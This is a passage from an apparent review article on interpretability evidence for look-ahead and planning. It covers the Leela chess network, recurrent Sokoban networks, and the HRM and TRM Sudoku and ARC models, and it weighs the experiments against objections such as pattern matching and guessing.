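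The tasks are also very narrow. The clearest cases involve two recalled facts, one rhyme, the word after next, and sums of two- or three-digit numbers. They need only a few dependent steps, no more than fine-tuned models managed on star graphs without writing anything down. The models are far less capable than the systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026. Haiku dates from 2024, and most of the others are open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

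## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The clearest tests on language models involved only two or three dependent steps. Chess players often work through more, and their steps are easy to describe. A player imagines a move, the opponent's reply and the next move, then judges the resulting position. Hand-written chess programs do much the same. Researchers who study a chess network therefore know to look for future moves as intermediate results, and they can check the best line with a stronger program.

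A network could also play well without looking ahead. For example, it could learn to recognise from the arrangement of the pieces when a knight can attack two at once, which is often a good move.

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without tree search, although it was trained on games that an earlier network played with tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and each square of the board is a token.

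The score of a move depends only on the last layer's activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

### Choosing positions that need calculation

Most chess positions don't require much calculation, even from people, so Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the site Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both players.

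The researchers used a second, much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters to discard the easy puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's correct moves a probability of 10% or less and Leela gave each at least 50%. They needed puzzles that Leela solves because, when it fails, nobody knows which of the many wrong lines it might have followed. They also wanted the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so there would be only one next move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, 2.5% of the original set.

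In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight on g6 with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. This line has three moves, counting each player's turn as one, but chess players call it a mate in two because they count only the winner's moves.

Activation patching also needs a second position to take activations from. If this position differs too much from the first, nearly every activation changes and the experiment reveals little. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network's rating of that move. From these, they picked the one that altered the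 weak network's move ratings least.

This selects changes that matter for a reason the weak network misses. In the example, the altered square is h6, between the rook's landing square and the king.

### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela assigned to the correct move.

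In the early layers of the example, the altered square h6 necessarily mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, g6 mattered most because the architecture makes the score of the knight's move depend on the activations there. Surprisingly, the most important square in the middle layers was h4, which the rook doesn't reach until the third move.

The same thing happened across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle. These averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% only to 37%. Picking the largest effect in every puzzle favours the comparison squares, so the difference is convincing.

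The squares of the opponent's moves didn't stand out in this way. The researchers suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter much, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### From the third move back to the first

If h4 holds information about the rook's future move, the network needs a way to carry that information to g6, where it can affect the choice of the knight move. In each attention head, a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights determines how much information each square takes from every other.

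When the researchers patched heads one at a time, the twelfth head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that lets the first move's landing square take information from the third move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18%, though the effect was smaller in most puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect. Changing one weight is an unusually precise intervention, since the network has about 1.5 million such weights.

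Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. They reasoned that Leela might use the rook heads to determine what a rook would attack after its future move. To test this, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from moving information out of the square where that piece lands. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so Leela could still represent the move. In puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

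The third line of evidence is a probe that compares two squares the way an attention head does. Given the landing square of the first move, it compares the activations there with those at every other square and predicts where the third move will land. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that the probe would be hard to interpret without the other experiments. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harms Leela's play, but so do other changes of similar size. The team has not shown that adding a direction from the probe makes Leela choose a different planned move.

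The effects also varied between puzzles, and some puzzles showed none even after the filtering. The effects were strongest in puzzles where the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. In the remaining 17% of selected puzzles, the effects were weaker, and zeroing the special weight in layer 12 did less than zeroing the rest of that head, so the evidence for this particular head comes mainly from sacrifices.

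### Longer lines and alternatives

Jenner and colleagues looked only at the best line in each position, and followed it for just three moves. Cruz used the same network and methods to study the fifth and seventh moves, adding about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions.

Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a network with random weights, so the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. Cruz describes this as information about the board up to seven moves ahead, counting the move Leela is about to play as the first. The seventh move is therefore six turns away and is Leela's own fourth.

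How much a future move mattered depended on the two moves before it. It mattered most when the player had just moved to a square and the opponent had captured there, as on g6. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when it landed where the opponent had just moved. This order held for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh.

The head that Jenner and colleagues had found in layer 12 also carried information to the first move's square from the fifth move's square, and in some puzzles from the seventh's. Cruz therefore thinks that Leela uses one mechanism at several points in a line. But some types of puzzle didn't fit this pattern, and the head's average effect varied widely. It was 0.73 in three-move puzzles with a capture on the first square, while in two of the other three types no head had a strong effect. The same head was more active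 when the line ended in checkmate, and a neighbouring head was more active when it didn't.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. This required positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and gave one continuation after each a fairly high probability. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the square where either line's third move lands often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move.

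This shows that Leela represents two futures in the same forward pass and that both affect its choice. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them, because the move probabilities have to add up to 100%. Anything that makes B less attractive therefore raises the probability of A, even if the network evaluated the two lines separately.

An informal test that Jenner described to Filan avoids this problem because it uses Leela's prediction of the game's result. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack, interfering with one left the predicted chance of winning high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. A network that represented either attack as sufficient would behave like this. The team never published the test because they had no reliable way to find many such positions.

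Together, these results are evidence of somewhat more than look-ahead along one line, though a search of two lines of three moves would be very small. Cruz also concedes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Patterns that span several moves

When Jenner and colleagues presented their results on LessWrong, the user p.b. objected that a network that only recognises patterns would produce the same measurements, provided the patterns spanned several moves.

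With enough examples, a network could learn when the knight sacrifice works without ever following the moves in order. During training, it might first learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions from positions where the sacrifice fails, such as those where a black knight on g2 guards h4 and would capture the rook.

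Such a network would also need information about whether h4 is available to the rook. It might well store this information on h4 and move it to g6, so patching h4 or cutting the connection between the two squares would harm its play. A probe could learn that this pattern is associated with a rook move to h4. In p.b.'s view, the experiments detect information that any successful method needs but don't show how the network obtained it.

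The two explanations imply different behaviour in unfamiliar positions. A network that follows the moves could detect that a bishop spoils the mate even if no training game contained that defence, while one that stores multi-move patterns would need examples of that defence or a similar one.

Even if the objection is correct, Leela represents future moves and its choice depends on them. In the terms used for other networks, these are intermediate results that cause its answer. It is still unclear whether they come from a procedure that also works on unfamiliar cases.

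Jenner replied that the attention heads, in particular, seem to do the same job in a broad range of positions, which is unlike a collection of separate patterns. Cruz's finding that one head handles both the third and fifth moves supports this. But p.b. had already allowed for general components, such as circuits that compute whether a piece can reach a square, and thinks a pattern matcher could be built on top of them. The shared heads make it very unlikely that the network uses a list of memorised positions, but it could still be using a large set of patterns that share components. Jenner doesn't see a sharp boundary between such patterns and look-ahead.

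Cruz has a little evidence from unfamiliar positions. None of the Lichess puzzles seemed to have two first moves that both force mate in two, so Cruz composed a few. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. This could suggest that Leela lacks a general procedure, but its training doesn't reward it for finding the fastest win. In at least one of these positions, the layer-12 head still attended mainly to the squares of the two mates.

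### A test on composed problems

p.b. later looked for better evidence in problems that people had composed as puzzles. These positions seldom resemble real games, and their designers usually try to make the first move hard to guess. A network that depends on familiar patterns should therefore struggle.

p.b. started with 193,704 problems from the website of a German society for chess composition. Many used made-up rules or had solutions that a strong chess program couldn't confirm. In many others, White was winning anyway and the challenge was to win as quickly as possible. Removing these left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

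Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. When p.b. compared problems by depth, Leela overall solved more of the deep ones than of the short ones. If it depended on look-ahead, it should have solved fewer, because longer mates require calculating more moves, which makes them harder for people and search programs. p.b. suspects that short problems have more surprising first moves, since the composer has fewer later moves in which to be clever.

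The second comparison used the value network's predictions. If Leela had chosen a move because it had found a forced mate, it should have predicted a high chance of winning, regardless of material. For mates it solved, the average predicted chance of winning was about 40% at every depth, and for mates it missed it was about 30%. When White was far behind in material, the prediction fell to zero even in problems Leela had solved.

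Jenner answered that the problems may be too hard to show what Leela can do. Leela may have played the right first move in many of them because it looked natural, without understanding the position. For this reason, Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles the weak network could solve. p.b. had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it selects positions these networks do badly on.

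Jenner gives a reasonable answer but concedes that Leela can do well by playing natural-looking moves, even in problems designed to prevent this. The depth result is also weaker evidence about look-ahead than it seems. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides, which is about as far ahead as Cruz could detect any influence. Leela's success with mates in six or eight must therefore come largely from something other than look-ahead, whether or not it looks ahead in shorter ones. Mates in two and three are the informative cases, but there the composers' surprising first moves make the comparison unfair.

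The predicted winning chances are harder to dismiss, but later data on Leela's two outputs weaken the argument. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, first posted in August 2025 and since revised, reports that Leela's prediction for a position is, on average, close to the mean of its predictions for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the probability it gives each move. Leela can therefore rank the winning move first with a probability of, say, 40% and still predict a middling chance of winning, because it gives the remaining probability to moves that don't win. A predicted winning chance of 40% doesn't by itself show that Leela missed the mate.

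The same study gives some support to Jenner's claim about difficulty. The average predicted chance of winning was 63.0% for puzzles that Leela solved, which were chosen in much the same way as Jenner's, and 21.6% for a set that Leela got wrong even though its middle layers had favoured the right move. That gap is much larger than the one p.b. found, but the two sets of puzzles may also differ in ways unrelated to calculation, such as material.

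p.b. concluded that Leela might mix pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of its success. The first half of this fits the evidence. The second is too strong, because these problems are so unlike the positions in which Leela usually plays.

Another of p.b.'s ideas was to retrain Leela on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Ordinary tactical patterns would help little, but a general ability to follow moves should transfer. Jenner also expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition. Since both thought some transfer was possible, the result might not have done much to settle their disagreement.

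### Solutions that the last layers override

The puzzles that Leela gets wrong are also informative. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Elias Sandmann and two colleagues read out the move Leela would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the policy output.

These early choices made sense as chess moves. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the processed input alone to about 1,000 after layer 5, hardly improved until layer 11, and then reached 2,268 at the output. One puzzle contained the g6 sacrifice with the colours reversed. The first layers ranked captures highest. The top choice was a queen check that loses the queen after layer 9, and a quiet rook move after layer 12. The correct knight sacrifice had ranked first briefly in the middle layers and was the top choice at the output, with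 88%.

In other puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some earlier layer but not at the output. They found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under similar selection rules. They included a forgotten puzzle only if Leela found the rest of the solution once the correct earlier moves had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

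An obvious explanation is that the middle layers were sometimes right by accident, because early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves. About three quarters of the correct moves were checks, and a similar share were captures.

The researchers repeated Jenner's three experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Again, patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than nearly all patches to random squares in 85.9% of cases. Zeroing the special weight in the layer-12 head lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as in the solved ones. The probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

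The researchers also tested whether the earlier layers needed this information to get the answer right. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead seemed to be present and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Zeroing the one weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the head. The researchers treat 29.9% as a lower bound because information about the third move can also travel by other routes.

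So look-ahead contributes to many of these early solutions. But the early lead may have been luck in a good number of the 8,648 puzzles, so it would be an exaggeration to say that Leela had solved them all and then discarded the answers. p.b.'s objection applies here as much as it did to the original experiments.

A preference for safe play seems to push out the correct move. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. The researchers measured this preference with the scoring rules of an older chess program, which rate things like king safety and threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting Leela's king and avoiding the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

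They then steered Leela's activations in the opposite direction. They worked out which change to the activations would make Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, using ordinary positions rather than puzzles. They chose the layer and strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. With the same setting, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions helped much less.

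This is good evidence that a preference for safety keeps Leela from playing many of these moves. It is less clear that steering restores solutions Leela had already found. With the same steering, Leela solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no early solution to restore. Puzzles favor aggressive play, so making Leela play more aggressively would raise its score somewhat even if it looked no further ahead.

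The training objective doesn't explain the failures. Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that tree search spends most time on. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution. A preference for safety probably helps the network in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose, and carries over to the rare positions where the safe move is wrong. In normal use, the search around the network corrects most of these mistakes. The full program solved 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 800 positions.

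The researchers saw forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one network. For that network, at least, a wrong move is poor evidence that no look-ahead took place, because look-ahead can be present, and even favour the right answer, without deciding the move. Tests that count only right and wrong moves, like the comparison by depth, can therefore miss it.

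### How much of Leela's play depends on look-ahead

The experiments establish that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move, but only for a narrow set of positions where a weak network fails and the best line is nearly forced. Jenner says that these mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal ones.

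A network may look ahead even in positions where no look-ahead is found. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because it is probably hard for a network to switch whole circuits off. In easy positions, heuristics would already give the right move, so removing the look-ahead would have no visible effect. If so, the share of positions with a visible effect measures how often look-ahead determines the move rather than how often it occurs.

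None of these studies measured how much look-ahead improves Leela's play over whole games. Researchers could block the known connections between future and present moves, let Leela play a few thousand games, and see how far its rating falls. They would need to block equally important connections elsewhere for comparison, since any damage lowers a rating. They would underestimate the effect if Leela also uses connections that nobody has found.

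Showing that Leela uses a general search procedure would require different evidence. Cruz suggests testing it on chess with slightly different rules, where stored patterns would sometimes be wrong. The most direct test is still p.b.'s proposal to withhold one tactical pattern from part of the training data. This would require training a new network, because Leela has already learned from games that contain the pattern.

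## Planning inside recurrent networks that solve puzzles

The chess network Leela computes each move in a single pass, so researchers cannot watch a plan develop over time. A recurrent network keeps a memory between runs, so researchers can compare the memory at different moments. They have done this in most detail with the DRC, the Sokoban network that runs its three layers three times before each move. Each of these runs is called a tick.

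In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have an 8-by-8 playing area. During training, the network loses a little reward for every step, gains some for each box on a target and gains more for finishing the level.

### Reading a plan square by square

To show that the DRC plans, Bush and colleagues had to show that it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They began with the first and had to guess what the network might keep track of. What happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on the squares next to it, so they looked for two facts about each square:

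- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if that ever happens
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if that ever happens

Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the network play the level to the end.

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the two facts about a square from its 32 numbers. As a baseline, they trained other probes that were given only what was on the board at that square. The memory probes did far better. Adding the eight surrounding squares helped the board probes a lot but the memory probes hardly at all, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square where it applies. The single-square probes can't have computed the routes themselves, because a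 route depends on walls and targets all over the board.

The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The researchers saw routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often with several growing at once.

They also made the network stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans matched the network's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. This shows that the plan was settling, but not that it was improving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that extra time also improves play. They trained their own DRC for longer, and six extra steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on levels that have long solutions. In levels where placing the first box too soon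 can block the rest, the network without extra time placed that box about four steps too early.

The network sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle before a push that it can't undo. Its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

### Steering the network onto a worse route

To test whether the DRC acts on its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them, the player had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In another 200, the player had to push a box to a distant target. The network normally takes the short route in both sets of levels.

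The researchers then took directions that the probes had learned and added them to the network's memory. They added the direction for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the direction for setting off along the long route on that route's first square. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used random directions of similar size as a control.

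| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This is strong evidence that the network uses the decoded plan. The random directions sometimes worked too, perhaps because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the network avoid it. Their success rates varied widely between sets.

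Steering was less reliable on ordinary hard levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change single actions there, they succeeded 49.3% of the time with the directions for boxes, but only 7.1% of the time with those for the player. One reason is that many alternative pushes in a hard level are blunders, and the network tended to avoid pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three other directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. The decoded box routes therefore control behaviour much more reliably than the decoded walking routes.

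### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the inside of the same network and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand. Twenty of them each represent pushing a box in one direction, so a high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. Ten represent the player's steps in the same way, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

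Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The long-range channel stores the second crossing until the first is over.

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A box that moves down from a square lands on the one below, so a forward kernel extends a "down" path one square down. A backward kernel extends the path one square up, where the box must have come from. Weaker kernels let a path turn a corner.

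Suppose a box stands on A1 and its target is C3, with letters for rows from the top and numbers for columns. Walls on A2, B2 and D1 leave the box one route: down to B1, down to C1, right to C2 and right to C3. In simplified form, the plan develops like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board activate "down" on A1, where the box is, and "right" on C2, next to the target.
2. A forward kernel extends "down" from A1 to B1, and a backward kernel extends "right" from C2 to C1.
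3. The forward kernel also starts to extend "down" from B1 to C1, but the wall on D1 contributes a negative value that stops it. "Right" is already active on C1, so the path from the box meets the path from the target.

The finished plan is "down" on A1 and B1 and "right" on C1 and C2. The channels for the player copy this plan, shifted by one square, because the player must stand behind the box to push it. As the box moves, the network erases the parts of the plan it has carried out.

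Sometimes a path hits a wall only after several squares. In one 20-by-20 level, the path that grew backwards from the target continued straight at a junction because the kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns. The path ended at a wall, which produced a negative value. The kernels that extend paths then carried this value back along the path until the wrong branch weakened and the other branch took over. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

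They repeated this test on positions from 512 levels where part of a plan was about to collapse next to a negative value. Making the value positive prevented the collapse 85.1% of the time in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones, where negative values also have other uses.

When two routes are open, the short-range channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and only the stronger one stays active. Removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

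The researchers measured how much the network relies on these stored paths by erasing what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute the erased values from the current board and the other channels. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this gap, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

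### Larger boards

The network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Its last layers fit only that size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced them with a probe that reads the next move. The modified network solved one winding level at 20 by 20 but failed at 30 by 30 and 40 by 40. The values in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

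Multiplying the weights of the memory-update kernels by 1.2 stopped the fading long enough for the network to solve the level at 40 by 40. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix describes a plan that got stuck in a loop at 1.4 on a board of that size.

This is unusually good evidence of a procedure that works on unfamiliar cases, because the researchers used the mechanism to explain why the network failed and then repaired it without further training. The architecture helps, since the same kernels apply everywhere on the board. Even with the repair, though, the plan fades again on still larger boards.

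Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other DRCs with different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network and in a network that plays Mini PacMan. Some of the DRC's behaviour remains unexplained, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

### Whether the DRC evaluates its plans

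The evidence that the DRC evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it forms them and acts on them. Bush and colleagues rely on examples from levels they designed. In one, the network's first plan pushes a box down into a corridor and along it to the nearest target. This route is short, but the box would block the corridor, so the player couldn't get behind it to push it further. Over the next few ticks, the network replaces this plan with a longer route.

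Negative values at walls explain how the network can reject a dead end. They don't fully explain the corridor example, in which the box's route is open and fails only because of where the player would be.

It is less clear whether the DRC also searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They found no representation of a plan's value, and the benefit of extra time didn't depend on how many positions the search algorithm A\* would have to examine. Their later paper showed that two routes can be active at once and compete, which weakens part of this conclusion.

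But the network seems to favor the route that connects first, rather than comparing the routes' lengths. In one test, the researchers gave it two partial routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with a gap of two squares in each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the gap was three squares in the long route and two in the short one, it chose the short one. It normally prefers short routes because they usually connect first, and nothing in the path channels seems to measure length.

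The DRC therefore evaluates plans in a limited sense. It can detect that a route won't work and replace it, but no one has found evidence that it estimates how good a complete route is. That is enough for planning if evaluation only has to catch bad plans, though it falls short of a search that ranks the alternatives.

### A network that jumps to the answer

The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in 2025, also runs the same layers repeatedly. It has 27 million parameters and solves Sudokus, mazes and ARC puzzles. A fast module updates one part of its memory several times, then a slow module updates another part. After a few such cycles, the network produces a complete answer. It can repeat the whole process up to 16 times, each time starting with the memory from the previous round.

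HRM learns from solved examples, not from rewards. For Sudoku, its developers trained it on 1,000 very hard puzzles and reshuffled versions of them, comparing its answer with the solution after every round. After training, it solved 55.0% of new puzzles of the same difficulty.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested HRM on puzzles that were almost finished, with only one row or one cell left blank. HRM often found the answer early but changed it to a wrong one in a later round, and it kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. On some puzzles with one blank cell, it was wrong in every round. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training data, which contained no easy puzzles. Adding a copy of each training puzzle with some of the blanks filled in eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 59.9%.

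They also followed HRM through individual hard puzzles. Averaged across puzzles, its error fell smoothly from round to round, but on a single puzzle it typically dropped to a moderate level, stayed there for many rounds and then fell to zero almost at once. In some failed runs the memory kept changing, and in others it settled on a wrong answer.

In one puzzle that Ren and Liu examined closely, the memory had two stable states, one right and one wrong. The network reached the solution in one or two rounds when they started it near the right state, but got stuck for many rounds or permanently when they started it near the wrong one. They scored each answer by the number of repeated digits in its rows, columns and boxes, so a correct grid scores 0. On the way from the wrong state to the right one, the score first rose slightly and then fell to 0. A process that only ever reduced conflicts would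 therefore stay in the wrong state.

### Whether "guessing" is the right word

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM resembles a person guessing more than one reasoning. If that is right, more guesses should help, and they did:

| Method | Hard Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Vote among versions of the network from 10 points in training | 64.2% |
| Vote after also renaming the digits in 9 other ways | 73.2% |
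| Both kinds of vote, plus easier puzzles in training | 96.9% |

The second kind of vote gives the strongest evidence that HRM doesn't use a general procedure. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, and HRM had seen renamed puzzles in training, yet renaming the digits changed which puzzles it solved. The failures on puzzles with one blank are also evidence against a general procedure, but better training data removed them.

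The sudden jumps are weaker evidence against reasoning. One wrong digit can force many others to be wrong, so a solver that corrects it may fix most of the grid in a single step. A benefit from repeated attempts doesn't rule out reasoning either, since some ordinary search programs restart from a random point when they get stuck. HRM can't be guessing blindly, because a Sudoku with 50 blanks has 9⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, ways to fill them, and 16 random tries would almost certainly fail. It must do most of the work of solving the puzzle to produce each guess.

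### Refinement on average

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, calling HRM's method "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They compared HRM with four other networks on hard Sudokus. HRM and two other transformers, which all repeatedly update their answers, got closer to the solution over 16 rounds. A transformer that ran once and a recurrent network that read the puzzle cell by cell without revising its answer still had more than 30 cells wrong.

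They also intervened on HRM's memory. Freezing the slow module's part after the first round lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 percentage points, but freezing it from the eighth round had little effect. Freezing the fast module's part had almost no effect. When they copied the slow module's part from one Sudoku into another, the answer shifted towards the first puzzle's solution, so this part seems to hold the developing solution.

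In mazes, the two parts partly swapped roles. From the fourth round on, copying in the fast part from another maze made 43–56% of the valid paths invalid, whichever round it was done in. Copying in the slow part had little effect before the last round.

These results are averages over puzzles, so they don't contradict Ren and Liu's. If each puzzle jumps to its solution at a different round, the average still improves smoothly, and Ren and Liu also found that their average improved smoothly.

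The term "constraint-aware" is also stronger than the causal evidence supports. Probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box, but removing the directions those probes used did no more damage than removing random ones. HRM's memory contains information about broken rules, but the experiment doesn't show that HRM uses it in that form.

### What the component tests found

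ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, tested HRM's parts separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM on the public tasks.

Repetition made a bigger difference. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. But much of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds but given only one to answer scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with only one. Giving the first network more rounds to answer added less.

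The ARC score is also poor evidence that HRM can work out new rules after training. When HRM answers, it receives the input grid and a code that identifies the task, but not the task's example grids, so it must have learned during training which rule the code stands for. Its training data included the example grids from the tasks it was tested on, though not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those tasks alone, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31%, compared with the 41% its developers had reported.

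ARC Prize agrees with Rodrigues and Kang that the hierarchy HRM is named for contributes little and that repetition contributes a lot. Rodrigues and Kang's single-level recurrent transformer solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. The studies differ on when repetition helps. Rodrigues and Kang's one-pass transformer lacked repetition both in training and in use, so comparing it with HRM can't show which of the two matters. Their freezing experiment shows that later rounds help on Sudoku. On ARC puzzles, repetition seems to help mostly by improving what the network learns. Neither study tests whether HRM guesses.

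### Runs that had not finished

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the tiny recursive model (TRM), a two-layer network that alternately updates a working memory and an answer. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus with 5 million parameters, and merging its two states into one lowered its accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. ARC Prize reports that a version with 7 million parameters scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

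TRM normally stops after 16 steps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) let two versions run for 512 steps on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other, so most of the apparent failures were runs that needed more steps.

Their results also confirm the jumps. In the first version, the network solved 283 puzzles only after step 16, and in 99.3% of these, one of the two memory states changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The memory then settled, and the network nearly always kept the solution.

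Of the 408 puzzles unsolved at step 16, half of those solved later were solved by step 62. If each puzzle had had the same chance of being solved at every later step, it would have taken until about step 195 to reach half. Either the puzzles differed widely in their chances, or some runs became trapped. The puzzles' difficulty ratings didn't explain which ones stayed unsolved.

The abstract of *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes failed TRM runs as trapped in stable wrong answers. Krishna and colleagues found that the memory kept changing strongly in runs that never reached the solution. Both can be true, because the error can stay level while the memory changes. But the first account suggests disturbing a failed run, for example by adding noise, while the second suggests only giving it more steps.

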